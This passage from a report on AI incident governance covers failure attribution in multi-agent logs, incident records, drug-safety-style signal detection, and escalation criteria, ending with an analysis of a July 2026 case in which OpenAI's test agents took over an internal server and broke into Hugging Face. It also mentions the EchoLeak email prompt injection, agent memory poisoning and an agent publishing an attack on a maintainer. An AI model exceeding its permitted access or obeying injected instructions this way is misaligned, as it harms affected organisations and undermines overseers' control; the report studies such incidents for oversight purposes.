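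"Investigation" may be too strong a word. A request for information is a preliminary step before formal proceedings, and in mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. It was also not public whether the Commission had sent simple requests or issued formal decisions, which companies have less freedom to ignore. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself, but it has about 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few. As GovAI points out, EU rules also do not require an independent outside investigation of an incident, so the Office depends heavily on what the companies send.

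Lawyers were still disputing the Act's reach on 17 October, when Constantin (2026) followed up the story in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta described the investigation but reported no outcome, and wrote that it was still unclear whether OpenAI had been required to report the break-in. Even if the Office decides that it was, OpenAI could object that the power to fine began after the July events.

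## Tracing a fault through logs and finding one in scattered reports

Reporting rules can bring two related failures to the same office, but someone there still has to recognise that they are related. Some researchers approach this problem by searching the full log of a single system for the step where it went wrong, which they call failure attribution. Others look for something in common among complaints from people who cannot see inside any system. In the invented week in June, the supplier of the hospital's dictation software could have tried the first approach, and a regulator that received all three complaints could have tried the second.

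### Finding the decisive step in a log

A team of AI agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with the information. At step 16, another agent left out *Demon Slayer* when comparing the rankings, and this mistake led the team to answer five instead of six at step 19.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected cases like this one in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* to test whether language models could find the mistake. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single question, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other system, Magentic-One, is a hand-designed team of five agents. It produced 58 logs of up to 130 steps.

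The goal is to find the "decisive error" in a failed run, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The test corrects one agent's mistake at a single step, keeps everything before it unchanged and lets the later steps adjust.

Nobody reran the systems to check. Three experts judged what would have happened, in three rounds:

1. They divided the logs among themselves. For each log they named the responsible agent, the step and the reason, and marked the cases they were unsure about.
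2. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone was persuaded, rather than voting.
3. Each expert checked another's labels, and they relabelled cases where the standards differed.

The work took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model read the whole log and named an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it considered a mistake. In binary search, it judged which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained. The table averages results over both kinds of system and over runs with and without access to the correct answer to the original question.

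| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log helps the model identify the agent at fault, because it can compare every agent's behaviour, but it makes a single step harder to find. The step-by-step method often stops before the model has seen what a mistake led to. Even its 14.2% accuracy at finding the decisive step is only slightly better than guessing, and on the longest logs all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

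The methods did better when their results were totaled across the Magentic-One logs, where all three correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. A company with hundreds of failures might therefore use a tracer to decide which component to inspect, even if the tracer is too unreliable to explain any one failure. But the comparison covered only four agents, so a correct choice is modest evidence.

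### Later methods and an easier test

Newer methods reconstruct how information moved through the run before they choose the step at fault. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the wrong answer and works backwards through the steps that supplied its information. A model then marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where it was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same attempt without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and the model judges whether repairing each one would have saved the run.

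The comparison includes GraphTracer, a specially trained model from 2025, and CHIEF, a 2026 method that arranges the log as a graph of causes. Each figure is the share of decisive steps the method found.

| Method | Hand-built system | Algorithm-built systems |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| Step by step (2025) | 6.9% | 17.8% |
| GraphTracer (2025) | 28.0% | 44.4% |
| CHIEF (2026) | 29.3% | 45.6% |
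| Liao and colleagues (2026) | 32.8% | 50.0% |

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result on the full set of 184 logs, finding the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%. Its software also maps which steps used which earlier results, and it correctly traced the missing film to step 16. The same language model (GLM-5.2) found only 17.9% of the steps when it read each log all at once, so newer models don't explain all of the improvement. An engineer who followed the software's advice would still start at the wrong step almost half the time, although the software's answer was within three steps of the right one in 71.7% of cases.

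Results are better on a larger dataset, Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes as containing 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted a known error into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so they knew which step was responsible. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues' method found that step 80.3% of the time.

However, the simple all-at-once method scored 69.7% on the same runs, up from 17.9% with the same model, so most of the difference must come from the test. A planted error probably stands out because everything before it belonged to a run that worked. In an ordinary failure, agents may make several mistakes, correct some of them and build on others. The 52.7% is therefore a better guide to what an investigator could expect.

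Even that figure is for runs already known to have failed. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that the evaluation in Who&When Pro therefore doesn't measure whether anyone could have caught the failure as it happened. In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers had the harder task of finding the bad answers among millions of normal ones.

### Disagreements about the right step

Faults are hard to trace partly because experts disagree about which step was to blame. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labelled 289 logs disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, one analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code, so they blamed different steps.

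The researchers conclude that language models are better at this task than earlier tests suggested, because those tests marked reasonable answers as wrong. When they sampled several answers from a model, the answers covered many of the steps that different experts had chosen. This is a fair criticism of tests that accept only one answer, but a test that accepts several is also easier to pass. An engineer given five plausible steps still has to decide where to begin.

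The datasets also use different rules for identifying the decisive error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 220 failures and took into account who was supposed to catch mistakes. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 4 and a checking agent lets it through at step 6. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run, which is step 4. Chen and colleagues would choose step 6, because the run could still have recovered until the checker failed. Both answers are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether the investigator wants to know where the error started or which safeguard should have stopped it.

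### The records that tracing needs

A log of what each agent wrote is often not enough to trace a fault. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the agents' outputs alone. In their own dataset, a tracer found the right step 30% of the time with complete records, but only 17% without the agents' inputs and the system description. Its accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell less, from 66% to 54%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy by another three percentage points.

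Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, group the necessary records into three kinds:

- **Activity logs** hold the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning, with times and identifiers.
- **System documentation** covers the exact version of the model and the software around it, and a log of what changed between versions.
- **Tool records** describe what each tool allowed the agent to do, what it returned, which errors it produced and what state it was in before and after.

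They don't want companies to put all of this in every incident report, because logs can contain private conversations. A report could include a redacted log and the system's exact version, while the company keeps the full records for investigators. The version is especially useful because it lets an office group incidents that involve the same system.

Without such records, outsiders could not fully diagnose EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Public notices described how the attack worked, but not whether the assistant had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two faults would need different repairs.

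Records can also expire before anyone needs them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a breach of its rules. In 2025 the company took 38 days to diagnose its three faults. If the 30-day rule covered all the traffic, the company had deleted the first week's records before it finished the diagnosis.

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period of six months for certain logs. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, warn that this may be too short when an attacker corrupts an agent gradually. For example, an attacker might plant a false note in an agent's memory in January that changes its behaviour in August. Pustozerova and colleagues want records of what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, and of which agent delegated work to which, neither of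 which the Act prescribes. But longer storage puts more private data at risk, and experts who advised the team also worried about attacks on the reporting systems.

### Why CAST does not look for one faulty step

Safety engineers object more broadly to searching for a decisive error. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed causal analysis based on system theory (CAST) to investigate accidents in complex systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. CAST treats an accident as a failure of control. The controllers, which can be people, organisations or automatic devices, are supposed to keep the system within safe limits, and each acts on its own model of what the system is doing. Investigators map what each controller controls and what information it receives, then ask what it was responsible for, what it did and why that seemed right at the time.

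From this point of view, the start of a chain is arbitrary. Cloudflare could have prevented its November outage by delaying the database change, writing the query more precisely or handling an oversized file without a crash. An engineer can get a single answer by always choosing the earliest weakness, but that doesn't make the other two less important.

Sometimes no single step is faulty. During the San Francisco blackout, each Waymo car that waited for confirmation was following its policy, and the remote staff presumably answered as fast as they could. A tracer that must pick one step would still pick one, perhaps a car's request at a junction where the traffic lights were out, and an engineer might then make the cars request confirmation less often. Investigators using CAST would also ask how Waymo set the number of remote staff and whether anyone was watching the queue of requests.

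Repairing the faulty step can also leave the conditions for the next failure in place, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026 when staff rebuilt the compromised server. A CAST investigator would have asked why the responders' colleagues had not told them about the message board. That question leads to a change in who informs whom, which an investigator would not think of from reading a log of the agents' steps.

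CAST is less useful while a failure is still going on. It takes a lot of time and many interviews, and it doesn't identify a particular line of code for the engineer on duty to change. Its conclusions are also hard to score, which makes it difficult to show that one team's analysis is better than another's. Ezell and colleagues take a middle position. They treat an agent's mistake as the end of a chain of causes that includes its training, its design and the circumstances of the task, but they still organise the search around one incident.

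Neither tracing nor CAST helps much before someone knows which systems to examine. For that, an investigator may have only complaints.

### A ratio from drug safety

Drug regulators have a similar problem. They receive reports of side effects from doctors and patients, but usually don't know how many people took each drug, so they cannot calculate how often a side effect occurs. Instead they compare reports with other reports. For AI products, the counts would be:

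| | Reports of the symptom | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The product in question | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio, [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)], divides the share of one product's reports that mention the symptom by the same share for all other products. A ratio of 1 means the symptom is equally common in both sets of reports.

A common rule is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, the chi-squared statistic is at least 4, and there are at least 3 cases. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what would be expected if the symptom were unrelated to the product. With large enough counts, chance alone produces a value of 4 or more in about one in 22 comparisons.

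In an invented example, three products share a component, such as a hosted language model, and each has 2 cases of missing text in 100 reports. All other products together have 20 cases in 4,000 reports.

| | Cases in question | Cases elsewhere | Ratio | Chi-squared | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three products | 2 in 100 | 24 in 4,200 | 3.5 | 3.3 | No |
| All three together | 6 in 300 | 20 in 4,000 | 4.0 | 10.4 | Yes |

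Each product meets the ratio condition but fails the other two. (Each product's comparison group includes the other two products, so it has 24 cases rather than 20.) Once an analyst pools the three products, 2% of their reports mention missing text, compared with 0.5% elsewhere, and the signal is clear.

The analyst can pool reports about different products only if the reports name the shared component. If half of the reports about each product did so, the pool would contain 3 cases in 150 reports. The ratio would be 3.6 and chi-squared about 5, just enough for a signal. If one more case report omitted the name, only two cases would remain, which is too few.

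A hospital clerk is unlikely to know which language model is inside the dictation software. The regulator could fill in that field itself if suppliers had to register the components of their products. The register would need dates and versions, because a supplier can switch models overnight.

The people who sort the reports must also label the same symptom the same way. If they file the hospital's complaint under "formatting" and the pharmacy's under "delay", the pool of reports about missing text will not include the pharmacy's, even if both reports name the component.

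The ratio is also weak because it depends on unrelated complaints. If the three products had a billing problem that produced 900 extra reports, they would have 6 cases in 1,200, or 0.5%. The ratio would fall to 1 and the signal would disappear, even though the products were no safer.

An analyst who checks hundreds of components every month will also find some signals that are due to chance. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but delay the detection of real faults.

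### A test that runs while reports arrive

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a test for whether a system harms some groups of people more than others. An analyst can check the test after every report without losing control of false alarms. Their groups are combinations of traits such as age and sex, but a group could also be everyone who uses a particular component.

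The test compares a group's share of reports with its share of users. The null hypothesis is that the group's share of reports is less than β times its share of users, where the analyst chooses β. With β = 2, a group that makes up 10% of users must account for more than 20% of reports before the test should flag it.

One version of the test works like a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with €1 for each group, and every new report multiplies the money by

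1 + λ(x − βμ)

Here μ is the group's share of users, x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. With μ = 10%, β = 2 and λ = 1, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If exactly 20% of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler has no advantage. If less than 20% do, the gambler loses on average.

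The analyst flags the group when the money reaches the number of groups divided by α, the acceptable probability of a false alarm. With 29 groups and α = 10%, that is €290. In a game without an advantage, the probability of ever turning €1 into €290 is at most 1 in 290. Across 29 groups, the probability of ever wrongly flagging any group is therefore at most 10%, however long the test runs and however often the analyst checks the results.

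A strong pattern reaches the limit quickly. If half the reports came from the group in this example, the gambler would typically need about 31 reports to reach the limit. The real test changes λ after each report so that the bets grow when the evidence supports them.

### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues applied the test to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination in the United States. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and processed the reports in the order they arrived. With β = 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. With β = 3, it flagged them after 80 reports, on 5 April. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk.

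This result is impressive, but it benefits from hindsight, because an analyst in early 2021 would first have had to decide to look at myocarditis. Dai and colleagues suggest that the early case studies could have prompted that decision. Choosing which symptom to look for may be the hardest part of detecting an unexplained failure in AI systems.

Their other dataset covered about 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large American lenders in 2019. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them under different assumptions about who complains, and tested 115 groups by race, sex and age. With β = 1.2, the betting version needed between 403 and 638 reports on average to flag its first group. The flagged groups' actual risk was 65% to 70% above average. Raising β to 1.8 increased the number of reports needed to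 between 4,629 and 16,425, so a slightly more demanding threshold can make the test far too slow to catch a new fault.

### What unreliable reports do to the test

The guarantee against false alarms applies to a group's share of reports, not its share of harm. If one group reports harm more readily than others, the test can flag it correctly and still mislead the analyst about its risk. Dai and colleagues show that if a group files at most b times as many reports per harmful event as the average, a flag at β means that its true risk is at least β/b times the average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the risk is at least 1.4 times the average. With β = 2 and b = 2, the flag shows only that the risk is at least average.

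The mortgage simulation shows the danger of such bias. In one scenario, refused applicants with the weakest finances complained most often, although their refusals were not the harm the test was designed to detect. With β = 1.6, a faster, approximate version of the test flagged groups whose true risk averaged only 5% above normal.

Complaints about AI products can be biased in other ways. A popular post about Claude getting worse might prompt thousands of users to complain on the same day, including some who would otherwise have blamed themselves. These reports would not be independent of each other, but the basic form of the test treats them as if they were. Dai and colleagues explain that an analyst can use a less restrictive model.

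The test also requires the group's share of users, which regulators rarely know for AI components. If an analyst believes that a model serves 10% of users when it serves 30%, and 30% of complaints involve that model, it will seem to cause three times its share of trouble even though its share of complaints matches its share of users. Even for vaccines, Dai and colleagues had to estimate the size of each group by multiplying the figures for age and sex. A regulator could ask the model's supplier for its usage, which the supplier would know, but the analyst would also need the total for the whole market.

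Missing information is just as serious, because the software can't assign a report to the right group if the report doesn't identify the component. The analyst must also list the groups in advance, so a component that nobody has listed will never produce an alarm.

### How incident databases group events

Dai and colleagues explicitly exclude catalogues of notable accidents, such as the AI Incident Database, from the kind of database they mean. Their test requires many individual reports about one system, whereas the AI Incident Database combines several press reports about an incident into one record. Its editors can mark other events as variants or related incidents, but the records rarely contain the details needed to confirm a shared fault. Ezell and colleagues observe that the database's public sources lack activity logs, system details and information about tools.

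*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers AI agents more closely. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidate records. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, sources, quotations, companies, dates and titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

Under the registry's rules, the curator makes one record for an event with several reports or a campaign with many victims. If attackers exploit a previously disclosed weakness, the curator makes a second record only when the exploitation has its own source and raises a separate question of actual harm. Each record has a permanent number and a quotation from a source, and fields that the source doesn't support are marked unknown.

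These rules prevent a widely reported event from being counted as ten. But they would also remove information that analysts need to pool reports. If one faulty component harmed 50 companies and the curator treated this as a campaign, the registry would contain a single case, which is too few for the usual drug safety rule. If the curator made 50 records, an analyst would still need a field that connected them. The registry records the company and the target, and can link to a public catalogue number for a known software flaw. That number would connect the records well, but a flaw gets one only after someone has found it.

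The registry also doesn't provide failure rates. Of 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm, but Kumar and colleagues show that this figure depends heavily on who publishes what. In the full registry, 179 of the 202 records of real attacks, attempted attacks and spontaneous failures involved harm, compared with 5 of the 285 records from researchers' demonstrations and responsible disclosures. Removing records from the ten websites that supplied the most raises the share involving harm from 24% to 40%.

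Several AI laboratories shared a contractor, and its name was the clearest link between the break-ins by their models. The contractor had neither made the models nor been attacked by them, so a curator who grouped records only by developer and victim would have kept the cases apart. These cases would test whether either database can connect related incidents.

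## Escalation rules from health and finance, tried on ten AI incidents

Anyone who receives a worrying report has to decide whether to escalate it, meaning pass it to a higher authority. Waiting until the cause is clear may take too long, but escalating every report would overwhelm that authority. Health officials and banks already follow written escalation rules that let people act before an investigation is over. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) drew on these rules to write criteria for AI, then tried the criteria on ten incidents.

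### Four questions about an outbreak

Under the International Health Regulations, each country assesses health events on its own territory. If an event may be an international emergency, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment (Article 6, in the text published by the Council of the EU).

Countries must always report smallpox, polio, SARS and any human influenza caused by a new subtype, as the UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* explains. For other events, officials use a flowchart in Annex 2 of the regulations. WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* gives its four questions, in the wording used before amendments in 2024:

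1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A country must notify WHO of an event if at least two answers are "yes." Otherwise, it does not notify WHO "at this stage" and reassesses the event when it knows more.

Officials do not need to know an event's cause to notify it. The flowchart covers events "of unknown causes or sources", and the annex lists an unknown cause as one example of what makes an event unusual. An unknown cause therefore makes notification more likely, whereas under most of the AI rules described earlier it delays the duty to report. In the vaping outbreak of 2019, officials could have answered "yes" to the flowchart's first two questions before anyone had identified a chemical as the cause.

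Words such as "serious" and "significant" require judgement, so two officials could answer differently. The list of four diseases avoids this problem, but only for diseases that somebody has already identified.

### Thresholds and recurring incidents in finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to report "major" computer failures and cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major" mostly with numbers. An incident is major if it affects critical services and meets at least two of the six thresholds below. A threshold is met if any one of the conditions in its row is met.

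| Threshold | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, more than 30% of financial counterparts, more than 10% of normal daily transactions by number or value, or any client or counterpart of special importance |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a material loss of clients |
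| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for services that support critical functions |
| Geography | An impact in at least two EU countries |
| Data | Damage to data that harms the company's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

Malicious, unauthorised access to a company's systems can qualify as a major incident without meeting two thresholds, as long as it may lead to data losses. The Commission reasons that such an intrusion may have serious consequences even if nobody knows its effects yet, so a bank can have a major incident before it knows what the intruder took. Companies may also estimate the number of affected clients when they cannot count them.

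DORA also has an aggregation rule, which the AI laws in California and the EU lack. Several smaller incidents count as one major incident if all of the following are true:

- They happened at least twice within six months.
- They have the same apparent root cause.
- Together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Companies must check for recurring incidents every month, though the smallest firms are exempt. Suppose a bank's payment app has 2 million users and fails for half an hour in March, May and July. Each failure affects a different 40,000 clients, costs €45,000 and meets none of the six thresholds. If the failures share an apparent cause, the bank counts them together, and the totals of 120,000 clients and €135,000 meet two thresholds. The bank must then report the failures in aggregated form, according to Springlex's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025). EU cybersecurity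 law has nearly the same rule for some companies outside finance, as Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) shows.

The word "apparent" helps because the bank doesn't have to prove the cause. But the rule only combines incidents at the same company. If a supplier's fault caused one small failure at each of five banks, no bank would have two incidents to combine, and none would have to report.

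### The eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues wrote their criteria to decide when an AI incident needs an international response, because the harm, the means of stopping it or its lasting effects are spread across countries. Each incident ends in one of three outcomes. "Escalate" starts an international response, "alert" shares information or offers help, and "discard" means no international action. Assessors apply the criteria in this order:

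1. **AI as a cause.** If assessors are at least moderately confident that AI was not involved, they discard the incident. If the evidence is unclear, they keep it and investigate further.
2. **Scope.** Some laws exclude areas such as defence. The framework proposes no exclusions.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Assessors escalate without waiting for harm if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if the weights of a dangerous model have leaked and nobody has confirmed that the leak is contained, or if the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system.
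4. **Patterns.** If an incident shares a root cause with a recent one, assessors judge their combined harm.
5. **Harm.** Assessors check whether the harm falls into a recognised category, such as physical injury, financial loss or damage to democratic norms. They escalate if it reaches level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale.
6. **Spread across borders.** They escalate if harm has occurred in at least two countries. They also escalate if it is spreading across borders and either requires action abroad or is irreversible.
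7. **Irreversible harm.** Even if an incident is contained, they escalate if permanent damage in one country has consequences for others.
8. **Near misses.** They issue an alert if a narrowly averted event would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could plausibly affect other developers or countries.

The immediate triggers resemble WHO's list of diseases, and the fourth criterion is close to DORA's aggregation rule. However, the fourth criterion defines a root cause more broadly and uses shorter time limits. It links incidents that share a technical cause, such as a model or dataset, within about 30 days. The limit is about 60 days for a shared context, such as the way companies deploy companion chatbots, and about 90 days for similar behaviour that arises in different models, because such patterns take longer to notice.

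For irreversible harm, assessors start with the worst estimate that fits the first reports and revise it later, because they may lose the chance to intervene if they initially rate an incident too low.

### How the ten incidents came out

Most of the ten incidents came from the AI Incident Database. The researchers chose them to cover cyberattacks, dangerous weapons, loss of control, and manipulation and psychological harm, along with newer problems such as interacting agents. They applied the criteria to each incident, recording where it would have stopped and what evidence would have been available at different times. They then varied some of the facts to see which changes would affect the outcome.

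| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers use Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Crossed a "red line" under SB 53 |
| Grok, xAI's chatbot, generates sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate | Cumulative harm and spread across borders |
| An agent platform, Moltbook, leaves its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Spread across borders and irreversible harm |
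| An agent publishes an attack on a software maintainer who rejected its code | Alert | Could be severe if many agents did the same |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No established link to AI |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to alert police to violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI was a possible means of detection, not a cause |
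| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign with AI-generated material | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| A linked network plants false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe combined harm |

The Moltbook case shows how the altered versions worked. Security researchers opened Moltbook's database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, some for agents with permission to use financial accounts. Moltbook secured the database within hours, so the actual harm was low. If criminals had found it first, the severity would have been 4 or 5 and the outcome would have been "escalate" instead of "alert". The ricin case would also have triggered immediate escalation if investigators had confirmed that a model helped to make the poison.

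The criteria worked best for severe events with a clear beginning and an identifiable AI system. They were harder to apply to harm that builds up from many small cases, to near misses, and to the military case, which would have been the most severe of the ten if the researchers had not excluded it.

The framework escalated the Russian campaign as intended, although the database records it as several incidents. Intelligence analysts and journalists had to connect these, because nothing in the AI developers' systems revealed the link. In a slower campaign, the time limits could prevent incidents from being linked, since each new incident must fall within the limit of the previous one. The framework cannot reopen an expired case when later evidence connects it to a new one.

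### Four reasons that rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify three weaknesses in the design of escalation rules and a fourth in the definitions and data the rules depend on.

One weakness is requiring confirmed harm, as California's law does when someone steals a model's weights. The researchers would drop this requirement when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. The Hugging Face break-in supports their argument, since most of California's definition depended on injuries that had not happened.

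Assessing each event separately is another weakness. A single fake image from Grok might have a severity of 2 or 3, but the millions it produced would together reach 4 or 5. At the peak, Grok generated about 6,700 sexualised images an hour.

The third problem is legal wording that nobody can test quickly. Under the EU AI Act, an incident can be serious if it infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". To turn this into a trigger, someone would have to list the obligations, decide what infringes each one and find signs of an infringement in a developer's data. The researchers want regulators to choose measurable substitutes in advance. This would make decisions faster, but they acknowledge that a rule based only on numbers can miss violations.

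Even a well-designed trigger depends on definitions and data that may be missing. The study's severity scale has no suitable levels for emotional dependence or loss of dignity. It also doesn't adjust for the victim's age, so Grok's images of children received the same score as images of adults. Developers hold most of the conversation logs and internal safety assessments, and the researchers don't expect them to share these unless the law requires it.

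### Tolerances for harm that never stops

Psychological harm from chatbots poses another problem for escalation rules because it is ongoing. OpenAI's estimates suggest that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model could weaken people's hold on reality or on their own values and decisions. It found a severe risk in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and a mild risk in 1 in 70 to 1 in 50. Conversations with moderate or severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

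Harm from a model used worldwide will always meet an escalation rule based on harm crossing borders. If officials escalate it permanently, escalation loses its meaning, but if they accept it as normal, they may not notice when it gets worse. Gomez and colleagues propose treating such harm the way financial companies treat fraud, which also never stops. A bank knows its usual losses and responds when they exceed an agreed tolerance, which can be set for their amount, rate of change or distance from the expected range. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, list agreed baselines for such harms among the next steps.

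Whether a gradual rise triggers an alarm can depend on the baseline. Suppose the share of affected users starts at 0.07% and grows by 1% a week, and the tolerance is a 10% increase. An analyst who compares each week with the one four weeks earlier sees a rise of only about 4% and never raises an alarm, even though the share grows by 68% in a year, to almost 0.12%. An analyst who compares each week with the original 0.07% raises an alarm in the tenth week.

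A limit on the rate can also miss growth in the number of people affected. If the rate stays at 0.07% while the number of users doubles, another 560,000 people a week are affected but the limit triggers no alarm. Regulators would therefore need limits on both the rate and the number. They would also need developers to measure the harm in the same way, since each company now in effect sets its own acceptable level.

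Tolerances would suit the complaints about Claude in August 2025, because some users always complain and the sign of trouble was a rise in complaints. A limit could have flagged the spike on 29 August, but probably not the problem in the earlier weeks, when Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation. The method cannot reveal a harm that nobody measures. In the Dutch benefits scandal, for example, officials would first have had to recognise that wrongful accusations needed counting.

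### How far to trust the stress test

Gomez and colleagues designed the framework, chose the incidents and judged the results themselves. This exercise was useful for finding weak points, which was their main purpose, but it cannot show how accurate the framework is. To measure accuracy, they would have needed independent experts to decide beforehand which incidents deserved escalation. The framework escalated half of the ten incidents, but these were well-known cases chosen to cover different risks, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often the criteria would raise false alarms among ordinary reports.

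Two of the ten incidents also belong to the same case, because the network that planted false stories was part of the Russian campaign. That campaign therefore accounts for two of the five escalations.

The paper's statements about severity are hard to reconcile. The researchers first say that the severity criterion correctly caught the Grok images once they considered the total harm. Elsewhere they say that neither the Grok case nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category, and that both escalated because they crossed borders. But their notes give the psychological harm a combined severity of 4. The statement about borders might refer to individual cases and the other two to the total harm, but the framework requires assessors to score the total when incidents form a pattern. The Grok images and the psychological harm would then both escalate on severity at level 4,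 and assessors would never reach the question about borders.

Both cases escalate either way, so the overall count doesn't change. But a regulator who wanted to copy the severity criterion would need to know whether it worked. The researchers conclude that it is "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm, which seems the safer reading.

The military case was discarded because of an exclusion, although the framework proposes none. The ricin case was discarded at the first criterion because of how that criterion was applied, although AI involvement was unknown and the written criterion says unclear cases should stay in while investigators learn more. The researchers suggest that such cases could be given a "hold for investigation" status.

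### The Hugging Face events under the three sets of rules

None of these rules applied to OpenAI's tests. The comparison below is this report's own analysis, not a finding by Gomez and colleagues or any regulator. It treats the health and finance rules as if they covered AI companies, leaves out the health question about travel and trade, and takes "international spread" to mean spread to other organisations.

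It also uses only what people knew on two dates. On 5 July 2026, the OpenAI staff leading the response knew that agents had taken over an internal server, but not that two groups of colleagues had already seen the message board on it. On 17 July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had broken into its systems, but not whose they were.

| Rules | 5 July, response leaders' knowledge | 5 July, all of OpenAI's knowledge combined | 17 July, Hugging Face's knowledge |
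|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Probably one "yes", so reassess later | Two "yes" answers, so notify | At least two "yes" answers, so notify |
| DORA | Depends on whether the access was "malicious" | The same, and a possible recurring incident | Major incident |
| Gomez and colleagues | Discard or alert | Discard or alert | Escalate on a literal reading, otherwise probably discard or alert |

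The takeover of the server was unusual under the health questions. The risk of spread was less clear to the response leaders, unless they knew that agents had been reaching the internet, which one team had seen in May. If OpenAI had combined its records, it could have answered "yes" to both questions and would have had to notify an authority within 24 hours, about five days before the break-in.

The DORA result depends on whether the unauthorised access to the server counts as "malicious". The access could have led to data losses. If the responders had suspected a criminal, they would have called the access malicious and the incident major. Once they learned that OpenAI's own agents were responsible, they could have argued that there was no malice. The server's downtime met at most one of the other thresholds, so without malice the incident was probably not major. Learning the cause could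 therefore have removed the duty to report it.

The AI framework's trigger for loss of control did not apply on 5 July because OpenAI could still stop its tests. As far as the response leaders knew, the harm was small and had not spread. The framework allowed an alert only if someone judged that a severe event had been narrowly averted, and the leaders had little evidence of that.

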